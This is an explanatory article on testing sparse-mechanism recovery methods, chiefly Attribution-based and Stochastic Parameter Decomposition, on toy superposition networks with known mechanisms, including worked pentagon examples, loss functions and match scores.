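# Testing sparse-mechanism recovery on toy models with known mechanisms

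## What is a sparse mechanism, and why test methods on networks whose mechanisms are known?

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix, adds a second list called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result. In most small test networks that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The entries of the matrices are called weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The lists that pass from layer to layer are called activations, and they change with each input. A neuron is one position in such a list.

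Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from weights and activations, which algorithm a trained network runs. This would be far easier if the network consisted of mechanisms, meaning parts of the computation that each do one job and matter only on some inputs. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) imagine a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights responsible may be spread across many neurons in several layers, but on an input unrelated to the sky, it should be possible to ablate them (set them to zero) without changing the output. Such mechanisms are called sparse because any one input uses only a few of them. Researchers don't yet know whether large networks have this structure, and Braun and colleagues add the caveat "if such mechanisms exist".

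Three families of methods try to find sparse mechanisms. Parameter decomposition writes a network's weights as a sum of components, only a few of which are needed for any one input. A transcoder is a wide replacement layer trained to predict the original layer's output from that layer's input, while most of the transcoder's units stay at zero. Sparse-connectivity methods search for units that are sparsely connected as well as sparsely active.

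The building block in much of this work is the rank-one matrix, the simplest kind of nonzero matrix. It measures how far the incoming activations point along one direction and writes the result along another.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a curve in an image or of a famous name in a sentence. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found a strict definition hard to give in *Toy Models of Superposition*, so they used working ones. They treat each feature as a direction in activation space. The activation vector is then a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present.

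A layer with two dimensions has room for only two directions at right angles. If it represents five features, some of their directions must overlap, and the features are in superposition. This overlap causes interference, meaning that a reading of one feature's strength also includes a fraction of the others.

Elhage and colleagues built a test network to see when training produces superposition. Its input $x$ is a list of numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero most of the time and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ squeezes the list into a narrower layer, the transpose of the same matrix expands it again, and a bias and a ReLU clean up the result:

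$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

The network is trained only to reproduce its input, by minimising the squared difference between $x'$ and $x$. Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$ in the narrow layer. Without the ReLU, the best such network keeps only as many features as the narrow layer has dimensions, but with the ReLU and sufficiently sparse inputs it keeps more.

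Take five features and two dimensions. When all five are equally important and each is active 5 percent of the time, Elhage and colleagues found that the columns settle into a regular pentagon. Suppose for simplicity that each column has length 1. Neighbouring columns are then 72 degrees apart and the others 144 degrees apart, so the entries of $W^\top W$ are 1 on the diagonal and elsewhere either cos 72° = 0.309 or cos 144° = −0.809. Set every bias to −0.309 and switch on feature 1 alone, at full strength:

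| Feature | Before the bias | After the bias | Output | Output with column 1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (active) | 1 | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.691 |
| 2 and 5 (72° away) | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 (144° away) | −0.809 | −1.118 | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU removes the negative interference without changing the active feature's output. The bias removes the positive interference but also lowers the active feature's output by 0.309. Trained networks compensate with columns somewhat longer than 1, which is why Elhage and colleagues saw pentagons that do not lie on the unit circle. With a length of about 1.2 and a bias of −0.447, the network would output exactly 1 for an input of 1, but 0.28 for an input of 0.5.

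Rearranging the columns would not help much. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the total squared overlap of unit directions. For five directions in a plane, the bound is 7.5, and the pentagon meets it exactly.

This network can serve as a test because of the last column of the table. If we replace $W$ with a matrix that keeps column 1 and is zero everywhere else, the output does not change. Braun and colleagues write this matrix as $Z^{(1)} = W_{:,1}e_1^\top$. It maps feature 1 of the input to the first direction of the pentagon. There are five such matrices, one per feature, and they add up to $W$. Each has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have, and when only one feature is active, a single matrix is enough to produce the output. Braun and colleagues call these matrices "reasonable candidates" for the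 network's true mechanisms, and a method passes the test if it finds them from the trained network without being given them.

The five columns are only candidate mechanisms because they can fail to explain the output when several features are active at once. When features 1 and 3 are both at full strength, their directions add up to a vector of length 0.618 that points exactly along feature 2. The full network therefore outputs 0.309 for feature 2, which is absent, and zero for the two features that are present. If we keep only columns 1 and 3, the output is zero everywhere, so the ablated network disagrees with the full one. A better decoder could not fix the full network's error, because the narrow layer holds the same numbers as it would for feature 2 alone at strength 0.618. If the features are independent and each is active 5 percent of the time, two or more are active together on about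 2.3 percent of inputs, or roughly one in ten of the inputs with any active feature. On sparse data, the five columns are therefore a good approximation of the network's mechanisms.

### Storing features and computing with them

The pentagon network stores five numbers in two dimensions and then reconstructs them. Its one nonlinear step only corrects errors that the storage introduces. Useful networks also have to compute something new from what they store, which is a different task and takes more resources. A layer computes in superposition when it computes more nonlinear functions of sparse inputs than it has neurons, with several functions sharing each neuron.

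Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute value of each input. A circuit dedicated to one feature would need two ReLU neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values. With sparse inputs, the trained network instead shared neurons between features. Shi and colleagues describe one pattern of sharing, in which a neuron drives the correct output but also an unrelated one. A second neuron pushes the unrelated output below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

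In theory, a network can store many more features than it can compute. Shi and colleagues report results by Adler and Shavit (2024) on features that are either on or off. If only a few are on at once, a layer of width $m$ can store a number of them that grows exponentially with $m$. The limit on computing applies to a network of fixed depth and numerical precision that must be able to produce any ordered list of "both A and B are on" outputs, given suitable weights. The length of the list can grow no faster than about $m^2/\log m$. Doubling the width therefore roughly squares the number of features the layer can store but raises the limit on outputs less than fourfold. One particular list may need a narrower network, since the limit is for a design that must be able to produce every such list.

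This difference determines how easily a tester can write down the right answer. In the pentagon network, the answer can be read from the columns of a single matrix. In a network that computes, one function may use half a dozen neurons that each also serve other functions, so the tester has to consider the weights into and out of those neurons together. Braun and colleagues also tested their method on a network with 50 neurons that has to output 100 ReLU functions, a set-up they named compressed computation. Whether that network computes in superposition is still disputed.

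### How a mechanism comes to be known

"Known" covers several situations that differ a good deal in how much they can bear.

We can be surest of a network's mechanism when somebody built the network by hand. Braun and colleagues, for example, set the weights of one network by hand so that it computes a gated trigonometric function over several layers. In a construction by Hänni and colleagues (2024), which Shi and colleagues explain, each neuron is connected to a random subset of on-off inputs and has a bias of −1, so it fires only when at least two of its inputs are on. Averaging the neurons connected to two inputs, A and B, then shows whether both are on. The designer can prove how this network works, but it may be unrealistic. The proof gives no reason to think that training would ever find such weights, and it holds only for very wide layers. For a million inputs, one factor in the required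 width is about 25 billion.

A compiler can automate the work of building a network by hand. *Tracr* (2023) presents one that turns human-readable programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The source code then specifies the mechanism that a method should recover. The mechanism is known with as much certainty as in a hand-built network, but the network is just as artificial, and the paper names reverse-engineered circuits as the more realistic alternative.

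The pentagon network belongs to another class, in which training determines the weights. We can still read the mechanism from them because the network has a single small matrix and the experimenter defined the features. Certainty about the mechanism depends on the sparsity of the data, as the example with two active features showed, and on inspecting the particular network. Elhage and colleagues had to fit their two-dimensional models several times and keep the best, since training often stopped at worse arrangements. When they made one feature much rarer than the other four, those four formed two pairs of opposite directions instead of a pentagon, and the network no longer represented the rare one. Someone who assumed the pentagon from the task alone would have tested methods against the wrong mechanism.

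The weakest case is a mechanism that researchers worked out by experiment on a network trained for a real task, because such findings can be wrong or incomplete. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a case in which two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third judged both partly correct. If a decomposition method's result differs from a mechanism found this way, the error may be in either one, and the difference alone does not show which.

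### Why not test on language models directly?

Nobody chose a language model's features, and nobody can list them, so there is no known answer to check a method's results against. Elhage and colleagues gave this as their reason for using synthetic data. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), who assembled 121 compiled programs as a testbed in *TracrBench*, likewise argue that the lack of a known map from weights to functional roles holds back the evaluation of interpretability methods.

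Language model researchers therefore rely on indirect scores. They check how well a method reconstructs the activations, or whether a second language model can predict from a verbal description when a unit will be active. These scores can be high for the wrong reasons. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) on sparse autoencoders, which are wide layers trained to rebuild a network's activations from a few active units. Korznikov and colleagues kept parts of these layers at or near their random starting values and trained the rest. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on the description test, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

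The same group also measured recovery directly, using artificial activations they generated from 3,200 known random directions in 100 dimensions. Two common autoencoder designs accounted for about 67 percent of the variance but recovered 3 of the 3,200 directions. A third design recovered 99.9 percent of them. Reconstruction is a poor guide to whether an autoencoder has found the true directions, but it may be the only measure available on a language model.

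### Why matching outputs proves little

A method's account of a network can give the right outputs and still get the mechanism wrong, because networks with the same outputs can work differently inside. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, to track whether a string of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100 percent accuracy. They then looked for the smallest group of hidden units that carries the answer, by transplanting activations from one input to another. The group had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. They also constructed a pair of networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs at a set delay are identical for every input, so no number of trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay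 can tell them apart. Recording one interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

A replacement for part of a network, such as a transcoder, may predict all the outputs of the original layer but compute them differently. Shi and colleagues therefore treat functional substitution and mechanistic faithfulness as separate claims that need separate evidence.

The difficulty persists inside a single network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to enumerate every candidate explanation. Many different sub-networks reproduced its behaviour without error, and a single sub-network could be read as several different arrangements of logic gates. They also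 overwrote internal values to check whether the network responded as a proposed algorithm predicted, and both of the algorithms they tried passed perfectly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), describing this work, reports that the number of valid explanations grows dramatically with network size.

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts what the network will do and lets people steer it. This seems right for many practical purposes. But it doesn't help a method whose main claimed advantage is finding the network's own mechanisms, because whether the method finds them doesn't depend on how useful its explanations are.

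Parameter decomposition is stricter. Braun and colleagues require the components to sum to the original weights, a property called parameter faithfulness. They point out that matching the network's behaviour does not guarantee this, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. The requirement rules out many wrong decompositions, but simply splitting the network into its individual neurons also satisfies it. In the cases that matter, that split is wrong because each neuron takes part in several mechanisms. We can only check whether a method has found the right components by testing it on a network whose mechanisms are already known.

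## How does parameter decomposition work?

The parameter vector $\theta^*$ lists all the weights of a network. Parameter decomposition splits it into components $P_1, \dots, P_C$, which are vectors of the same length that add up to $\theta^*$. Braun and colleagues call this requirement faithfulness. Splitting a network into its neurons also satisfies it, so a useful method needs further requirements. They add minimality, which means that only a few components should be needed for any one input, and simplicity, which in practice means that each component should involve few layers and have a low rank in each. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it.

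Dropping either simplicity or minimality allows a useless decomposition. Without simplicity, the whole network could count as one component, since that component contains all the weights and is the only one any input needs. Each weight could be its own component if minimality were dropped instead, and one input might then need thousands of them.

### Counting bits

The aims come from the minimum description length principle, under which the best description of some data is the shortest. Braun and colleagues apply it by counting the bits needed to record which components the network used on an input and how much each one mattered. Suppose there are $C = 1{,}024$ components and we use $\alpha = 8$ bits for each component's contribution. Listing every contribution takes 8,192 bits. If only ten components matter, listing just those ten takes 180 bits, because each needs 10 bits to identify it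 ($2^{10} = 1{,}024$) and 8 bits for its contribution. Minimising description length therefore favours decompositions that need few components per input.

Simplicity enters because a component can have a rank above one. Two separate rank-one components cost 36 bits on an input that uses both. If we merge them into one component of rank two, they share a catalogue number and cost 26. But on an input that uses only one of them, the merged component still costs 26 bits, where the separate one would have cost 18. Merging saves 10 bits in one case and wastes 8 in the other, so it pays if both are active on more than 44 percent of the inputs that use either. In general, the cost of an input is

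$$L_{\text{MDL}}(x) = \log_2 C \cdot n(x) + \alpha \cdot R(x),$$

where $n(x)$ is the number of active components and $R(x)$ is the sum of their ranks over all the weight matrices. The first term rewards minimality and the second simplicity.

The researcher's choice of $\alpha$ sets how finely the method divides the network, so the principle alone does not determine how many mechanisms a network has. With a very large $\alpha$ every component has rank one, and with $\alpha = 0$ all components merge back into the original network.

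The formula also doesn't directly measure what researchers want, which is a short account of the computation. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) concede in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that a short description of the weights in use is only a proxy for this. Rank can mislead, for instance, when two networks do essentially the same computation, one within a single layer and the other across several. The formula may give the second version a higher value because its rank is higher, although its algorithm is no more complicated.

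### When does the network not need a component?

Removing all the supposedly unneeded components at once and checking whether the output changes is too weak a test, because their effects can cancel out. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, 2, and we split that weight into components of 2, 5 and −5. Removing the 5 and −5 together leaves the output unchanged, so only the first component seems necessary. But if we remove only the −5, the network multiplies by 7.

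Braun and colleagues describe a larger version of the same trick. Someone trains a set of networks, each matching the target network on one task, without examining the target's internals. These networks become the components, along with one more that equals the target's weights minus their sum. The components then add up to the target's weights, and each task needs one component, but they may have nothing to do with how the target works.

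They therefore adopt a stricter rule: it must be possible to remove the unneeded components in any combination, and also partially. Let $s_c(x)$ be 1 if the network needs component $c$ on input $x$ and 0 if it does not. Then the output has to stay about the same whenever we multiply each component by some number $m_c$ between $s_c(x)$ and 1:

$$f\Big(x \,\Big|\, \sum_c m_c P_c\Big) \approx f(x \mid \theta^*) \quad \text{for all } m_c \in [s_c(x), 1].$$

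Under this rule, the 5 and the −5 both count as needed, so the false split uses three components per input when one would be enough.

The rule depends on the assumption that mechanisms combine by adding their weights, which Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity. Theoretical constructions for computing in superposition approximately satisfy this assumption. That gives some reason to expect that trained networks do too, but this has to be tested experimentally.

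### Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

Nobody can check every combination of multipliers, so a practical method has to approximate the rule. Braun and colleagues published the first such method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), in January 2025. It starts with a fixed number of components, each of which has its own value for every weight that the method decomposes. Gradient descent then adjusts these values in small steps that reduce a total loss, while the target network itself stays fixed. (Biases are left out: they act as one extra component that is always on.)

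The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the target's weights and the sum of the components:

$$L_{\text{faithfulness}} = \sum_i \Big(\theta^*_i - \sum_c P_{c,i}\Big)^2$$

For minimality, APD first has to estimate which components matter on each input. It runs the target network and computes the gradient of every output, meaning the rate at which output $o$ changes as weight $i$ changes. Multiplying each rate by the component's share of that weight, and adding up over all weights, gives an estimate of how much the output would change without the component. The attribution combines these estimates over the $d$ outputs:

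$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\Big(\sum_i \frac{\partial f_o(x,\theta^*)}{\partial \theta_i}\,P_{c,i}\Big)^2}$$

APD then ranks the attributions of a whole batch of inputs together and keeps the largest, a procedure called batch top-k. With $k = 1.28$ and a batch of 2,048 inputs, it keeps 2,621 component-input pairs. One input may get three components and another none.

The selected components now have to do the work alone. APD adds them up separately for each input, runs the network a second time with this reduced set of weights, and compares the two outputs:

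$$L_{\text{minimality}} = D\Big(f(x \mid \theta^*),\; f\big(x \,\big|\, \textstyle\sum_c s_c(x) P_c\big)\Big)$$

Here $s_c(x)$ is 1 for the selected components and 0 for the rest, and $D$ is a measure of distance such as the squared difference. Reducing this loss makes the selected components better at reproducing the network's output on that input. That should raise their attributions on it and make them more likely to be selected for similar inputs later, which is how components specialise.

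Different computations can produce the same outputs, so in some tests Braun and colleagues also trained the second run to match some of the target's internal activations. Matching all of them would be a mistake, because theory predicts that unused mechanisms add noise to a network's internal values before a nonlinearity filters it out. Braun and colleagues had no principled way to choose which activations to match.

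The simplicity loss needs a substitute for rank, which jumps between whole numbers and so gives gradient descent nothing to follow. The substitute uses singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches its input along a particular set of perpendicular directions. The rank equals the number of singular values that are not zero. APD raises each singular value $\lambda$ to a power $p$, usually slightly below 1, and adds up the results over the matrices of the active components:

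$$L_{\text{simplicity}} = \sum_c s_c(x) \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p$$

The index $l$ runs over matrices and $m$ over the singular values of each. The underlying measure is called a Schatten norm. With $p = 0.9$, a matrix with singular values 1 and 0 has a penalty of 1. A matrix with the same sum of squared weights but singular values of 0.707 and 0.707 has a penalty of 1.46, so the loss favours low rank.

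The total loss is a weighted sum of the three, $L_{\text{faithfulness}} + \beta L_{\text{minimality}} + \alpha L_{\text{simplicity}}$.

APD is computationally demanding and fragile. Each component is as large as the full set of weights that APD decomposes. In the worst case, the number of mechanisms could grow in proportion to the number of weights, so memory use could grow with the square of the network's size.

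Choosing $k$ is a harder problem. It should match the average number of mechanisms per input, which nobody knows in advance for a realistic network. Even when the experimenter knows this average, the number of active features varies from batch to batch. If a batch has more active features than APD has slots for active components, training favors components that combine two mechanisms. APD must also fill every slot when there are fewer active features, which can split one mechanism across several components. Braun and colleagues saw both problems in the compressed computation network, depending on $k$.

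Finally, gradients poorly predict the effect of removing a component entirely. For example, a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(1 - wx)$ with $w = 2$ and $x = 1$ outputs 0. A slight change to $w$ leaves the output at 0, so the gradient and the weight's attribution are both zero. But removing the weight would raise the output to 1, so APD would train the wrong components on such an input.

### Stochastic Parameter Decomposition

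Five months later, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, proposed a method (SPD) that keeps the aims and replaces most of the machinery. It writes each weight matrix $W^l$ separately as a sum of rank-one subcomponents:

$$W^l \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} \vec U^l_c \, (\vec V^l_c)^\top$$

Each subcomponent reads along $\vec V^l_c$ and writes along $\vec U^l_c$. There may be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. Since each subcomponent has rank one and belongs to one matrix, SPD does not need a simplicity loss.

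SPD uses causal importance instead of attributions. Causal importance is a number $g$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input, and it limits how much the subcomponent can be shrunk without changing the output. A subcomponent with $g = 0$ can be shrunk by any amount or removed entirely, one with $g = 0.95$ can be shrunk by up to 5 percent, and one with $g = 1$ cannot be shrunk at all.

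Measuring causal importance directly would take far too many ablations, so SPD trains a small network for each subcomponent to predict it. The network's only input is a single number measuring how strongly the activations point along $\vec V^l_c$. It has one hidden layer and a final function that clamps the output between 0 and 1. During training, this function slopes slightly outside the clamping limits, because gradient descent gets no signal where a function is flat.

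The predictions then determine how far SPD may ablate each subcomponent. For each one it draws a random number $r$ between 0 and 1 and computes a mask:

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r$$

The mask multiplies the subcomponent. If $g = 1$, the mask is 1 whatever the value of $r$, and if $g = 0$, the mask equals $r$. For example, importances $g = (1, 0, 0)$ and random numbers $r = (0.4, 0.7, 0.1)$ give the masks $m = (1, 0.7, 0.1)$.

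We can see what such a mask does by applying it to the first three columns of the pentagon network while feature 1 is on at full strength. As before, every column has length 1 and every bias is −0.309. The masked matrix replaces both occurrences of $W$, and columns 4 and 5 are unchanged.

| Feature | Importance $g$ | Random number $r$ | Mask $m$ | Before the bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
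| 1 (active) | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.691 |
| 2 (72° away) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.216 | 0 |
| 3 (144° away) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.081 | 0 |

The outputs are the same as without the mask. If the predictor had wrongly given column 1 an importance of 0, its mask would be 0.4. Because the column acts twice, the value before the bias would be $0.4^2 = 0.16$. The bias would push this below zero, and feature 1 would disappear from the output. SPD's error would be large, and gradient descent would raise the importance of column 1 on inputs like this one.

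Training minimises four losses together. The first is faithfulness, as in APD but averaged over the $N$ weights of the target:

$$L_{\text{faithfulness}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l}\sum_{i,j}\Big(W^l_{i,j} - \sum_{c} U^l_{i,c}V^l_{c,j}\Big)^2$$

The second is the stochastic reconstruction loss, which compares the target's output with that of the masked network. Here $W'(x, r)$ stands for the weight matrices after masking, and $S$ is the number of random draws per training step:

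$$L_{\text{stochastic-recon}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} D\big(f(x \mid W'(x, r^{(s)})),\; f(x \mid W)\big)$$

With more and more draws, this loss comes to check the strict rule that unneeded parts can go in any combination. In practice Bushnaq and colleagues found one draw per step sufficient, because training takes tens of thousands of steps and each brings new random numbers. Masking every matrix at once makes the loss noisy, however. They therefore added a version that masks one of the $L$ matrices at a time and leaves the others as they are:

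$$L_{\text{layerwise}} = \frac{1}{LS}\sum_{l,\,s} D\big(f(x \mid \widetilde W_{l,s}),\; f(x \mid W)\big)$$

Here $\widetilde W_{l,s}$ stands for the target's weights with only matrix $l$ masked, using random draw $s$.

The predictors could satisfy both reconstruction losses by setting every importance to 1, since all masks would then be 1 and nothing would ever be ablated. The fourth loss prevents this by charging for importance:

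$$L_{\text{importance-minimality}} = \sum_{l}\sum_{c} |g^l_c(x)|^p$$

The full loss is $L_{\text{faithfulness}} + \beta_1 L_{\text{stochastic-recon}} + \beta_2 L_{\text{layerwise}} + \beta_3 L_{\text{importance-minimality}}$. A subcomponent keeps a high importance only on inputs where masking it would increase the reconstruction terms by more than its importance adds to the importance-minimality term.

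Even $p = 2$ works for SPD's importance penalty, although it would be a bad choice for a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder could split one unit with activation 1 into two with activation 0.5 and halve its penalty, from 1 to $0.25 + 0.25$. But if SPD splits a needed subcomponent in two, the network needs both halves, so each has an importance of about 1 and the penalty doubles.

Under this definition, a circuit's subcomponents can be causally important even if removing that circuit alone would change nothing. Suppose a network has a circuit and a backup, either of which is enough to produce the output. Removing both would break the network, so at least one of them must have an importance of 1, and the fourth loss pushes the other towards 0. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish causal importance from the effect of removing a circuit alone when they discuss networks that repair themselves after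 an ablation.

Random masks can also miss failures. If the output goes wrong only when 20 particular subcomponents, each with an importance of 0, all have masks below 0.1, the chance of drawing such a combination is one in $10^{20}$. The 2026 successor method, adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), therefore adds masks chosen to damage the output as much as possible. It also penalizes how often a subcomponent is active.

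### What SPD repairs and what it leaves open

SPD uses much less memory than APD, even on a toy model. In the compressed computation network, the two matrices to decompose have 50 × 1,000 entries each, or 100,000 in total. APD used 130 components there, which at full size hold 13 million numbers. A rank-one subcomponent of one matrix takes only 1,050 numbers, so with 100 subcomponents per matrix, SPD stores 210,000, plus 9,800 for the predictors if each has 16 hidden neurons.

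SPD also has no $k$. The number of active subcomponents can vary between inputs, and the researcher sets only $\beta_3$, the weight of the penalty on importance. This still takes some care, but Bushnaq and colleagues describe $\beta_3$ as much easier to set than $k$. If inactive mechanisms had no effect on the output and training were free of noise, any positive value should work. For networks whose mechanisms are unknown, they suggest inserting a known one, such as an identity matrix, and choosing settings that recover it.

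SPD also avoids the unreliable attributions because it tests its predictions by ablation. For the neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(1 - wx)$, when $wx = 2$, a mask of 0.4 on the weight would give an output of 0.2 instead of the target's 0, which would increase the loss.

Two further changes probably help. APD trains only the selected components on each input, so a component that it wrongly leaves out gets no correction, whereas in SPD almost every subcomponent receives a gradient on every input. APD's simplicity loss also falls when a component merely shrinks, which works against faithfulness, while SPD penalizes importance rather than size. Bushnaq and colleagues present all of this as a hypothesis about why SPD is more robust. SPD introduced all the changes at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

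SPD does not provide a way to group subcomponents into full mechanisms. A rank-two mechanism shows up as two subcomponents that are always active together, and a mechanism that spans three layers shows up as at least three. In a toy network, the researcher knows the true mechanisms and can group the subcomponents by eye. Bushnaq and colleagues did this and left a general procedure to later work. This weakens the test somewhat, because the grouping relies on knowing the right answer.

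*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* introduced the first explicit grouping procedure, which again counts bits. It starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges pairs of groups, strongly favouring the merges that shorten the description most. In a language model, it only treats subcomponents as active together if they are active at the same position in the text, so it would miss a mechanism whose parts operate on different words. The researchers also did not tune $\alpha$ carefully.

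Grouping after training also has a subtler drawback. During training, the two halves of an unneeded rank-two mechanism must each be removable without the other, although the strict rule only requires that the whole mechanism be removable. Training may therefore reject an acceptable decomposition, and nobody yet knows how often this matters.

### Why not use singular value decomposition?

Singular value decomposition, a standard method, already splits any matrix $W$ into a sum of rank-one terms $\sigma_i \vec u_i \vec v_i^\top$. The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values, the directions $\vec u_i$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the directions $\vec v_i$. The method is fast and needs no training. But perpendicular directions cannot outnumber dimensions, so the number of terms, which equals the rank of $W$, cannot exceed the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller.

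The matrix of the pentagon network has two rows and five columns, and its rank is 2. Singular value decomposition therefore gives only two terms, and neither is one of the five candidate mechanisms. Both singular values of a regular pentagon are equal (about 1.58 for columns of length 1), so the decomposition can use any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane. If the first direction runs along column 1, feature 1 needs only the first term, but each of the other four features needs both. An input with one active feature then needs 1.8 terms on average, compared with exactly one if we split the matrix into its columns.

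Parameter decomposition can find all five because it does not require perpendicular directions. Five rank-one matrices can add up to a rank-two matrix in infinitely many ways, so the method needs another way to choose among them. SPD uses ablation to find the split in which the fewest pieces are needed on a typical input, judged by the final output after the ReLU has removed the interference. Singular value decomposition uses only the matrix, so it cannot take the inputs or the ReLU into account.

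The five columns are the better decomposition of this matrix only because its inputs are sparse. If all five features were active on every input, each input would need all five columns but only two singular terms, so the importance loss would be lower for the singular terms.

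## Does parameter decomposition recover the toy model of superposition?

The pentagon network is the simplest test of APD and SPD, because its candidate mechanisms are the five columns of its weight matrix. Braun and colleagues ran APD on it and on a larger network of the same design, with 40 features in 10 dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues later ran SPD on networks of both sizes. In all the networks, each feature is active on 5 percent of inputs. Both methods found the columns, although the ones APD found were roughly a tenth too short.

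### Scoring a match

Both groups used the same two scores. The first is about direction. For each column of the target matrix $W$, the tester looks at the same column in every component and picks the component whose column points most nearly the same way. The mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) averages the agreement over the $n$ features:

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_c \frac{P_{c,j}\cdot W_j}{\lVert P_{c,j}\rVert\,\lVert W_j\rVert}$$

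Here $W_j$ is column $j$ of the target and $P_{c,j}$ is column $j$ of component $c$. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The mean L2 ratio (ML2R) then compares lengths, using the component $c(j)$ that won the first comparison:

$$\text{ML2R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\lVert P_{c(j),j}\rVert}{\lVert W_j\rVert}$$

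A perfect decomposition scores 1 on both MMCS and ML2R. If a method split every column into two identical vectors, each with the column's direction and half its length, the MMCS would stay at 1 and the ML2R would fall to 0.5.

Both scores measure only how well the components match each column of $W$, so anything left over doesn't affect them. A method could add a useless component and its exact negative, which cancel in the sum, without changing either score. A single component equal to $W$ would score 1 on both, since it contains every column. SPD's subcomponents cannot equal $W$ because they have rank one, though one of them could still match two columns that point in opposite directions.

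A high direction score is also easy to get by chance in two dimensions. Twenty components with random directions would score about 0.98 on the pentagon. In ten dimensions, fifty random components would score only about 0.66, so a high score on the larger network is much stronger evidence.

| Network | APD direction (MMCS) | APD size (ML2R) | SPD direction (MMCS) | SPD size (ML2R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
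| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

If all of APD's columns were off by the same angle, these scores would correspond to errors of about 4 and 5 degrees. The scores don't cover leftover components, so we have to look at the components themselves. In the SPD run on the smaller network, Bushnaq and colleagues provided 20 subcomponents. Five each learned one column, and the other 15 ended up with negligible size.

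### Why APD's columns are too short

APD's components add up to $W$, so the missing tenth of each column must be in the other components. The network uses each column twice, so the shrinkage applies twice. In the pentagon with columns of length 1 and biases of −0.309, the full network outputs 0.691 when feature 1 is on. If feature 1's component holds 0.893 of column 1 and works alone, the value before the bias is $0.893^2 = 0.797$ and the output is 0.488.

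Braun and colleagues speculate that the shrinkage comes from a conflict between APD's minimality loss and its simplicity loss, which falls whenever a component shrinks. They suspect that interference makes the conflict worse, because each component picks up a little of the other mechanisms as it learns to reproduce the noise in the target's output.

A small calculation shows how overlap could encourage this. In the run on the smaller network, the exponent in the simplicity loss was 1, so the loss added up the singular values. Suppose we move a tenth of column 1 from its own component into the component for feature 3. The first component's penalty falls by 0.1, but the other's rises by only 0.062, because columns 1 and 3 lie partly along the same line. Since both features are active equally often, the move lowers the simplicity loss. If the columns were at right angles, the loss would barely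 fall.

SPD has no penalty on size, which is Bushnaq and colleagues' explanation for why its columns keep their length.

APD was also brittle on the pentagon. Braun and colleagues got it to work only by computing the attributions from APD's own components instead of from the target network, a change that did not help in other settings. They again blame interference in the two-dimensional space. The overlaps between pairs of columns fit this explanation. The typical (root-mean-square) overlap is 0.61 in the pentagon, compared with 0.28 for 40 columns spread as evenly as possible in ten dimensions. But the larger network does not have less interference in total, because an average of two features are active per input there, compared with 0.25 in the pentagon. The larger network may be easier for APD because its interference is made up of smaller contributions.

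### Inputs on which the answer key is wrong

The scores measure agreement with the columns of $W$, which are only approximately the network's mechanisms. When features 1 and 3 are both on at full strength, the network falsely outputs 0.309 for feature 2. Ablating column 2, or even halving it, removes this output. Under the strict rule that unneeded parts must be removable without changing the output, column 2 therefore counts as needed on an input that does not contain feature 2, but the answer key lists only columns 1 and 3.

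Half of all pairs of features have columns 144 degrees apart. Two such features produce a false output whenever their strengths add up to more than 1, which is half the time. The key therefore fails on about a quarter of the inputs with two active features, and on roughly one in forty of the inputs with any active feature.

For such an input, with features 1 and 3 on, APD's attribution formula gives column 2 a value of 0.276 and columns 1 and 3 a value of 0.138 each, so the column for the absent feature ranks first. SPD's predictor for column 2 receives only the strength of feature 2, which is zero here and on most other inputs. The predictor therefore can't distinguish this input from those, and SPD can't avoid the error.

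Neither recovery score measures any of this, because both compare weights without running the network. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has yet tested whether parameter decomposition separates circuits from interference on a network whose known answer includes the interference.

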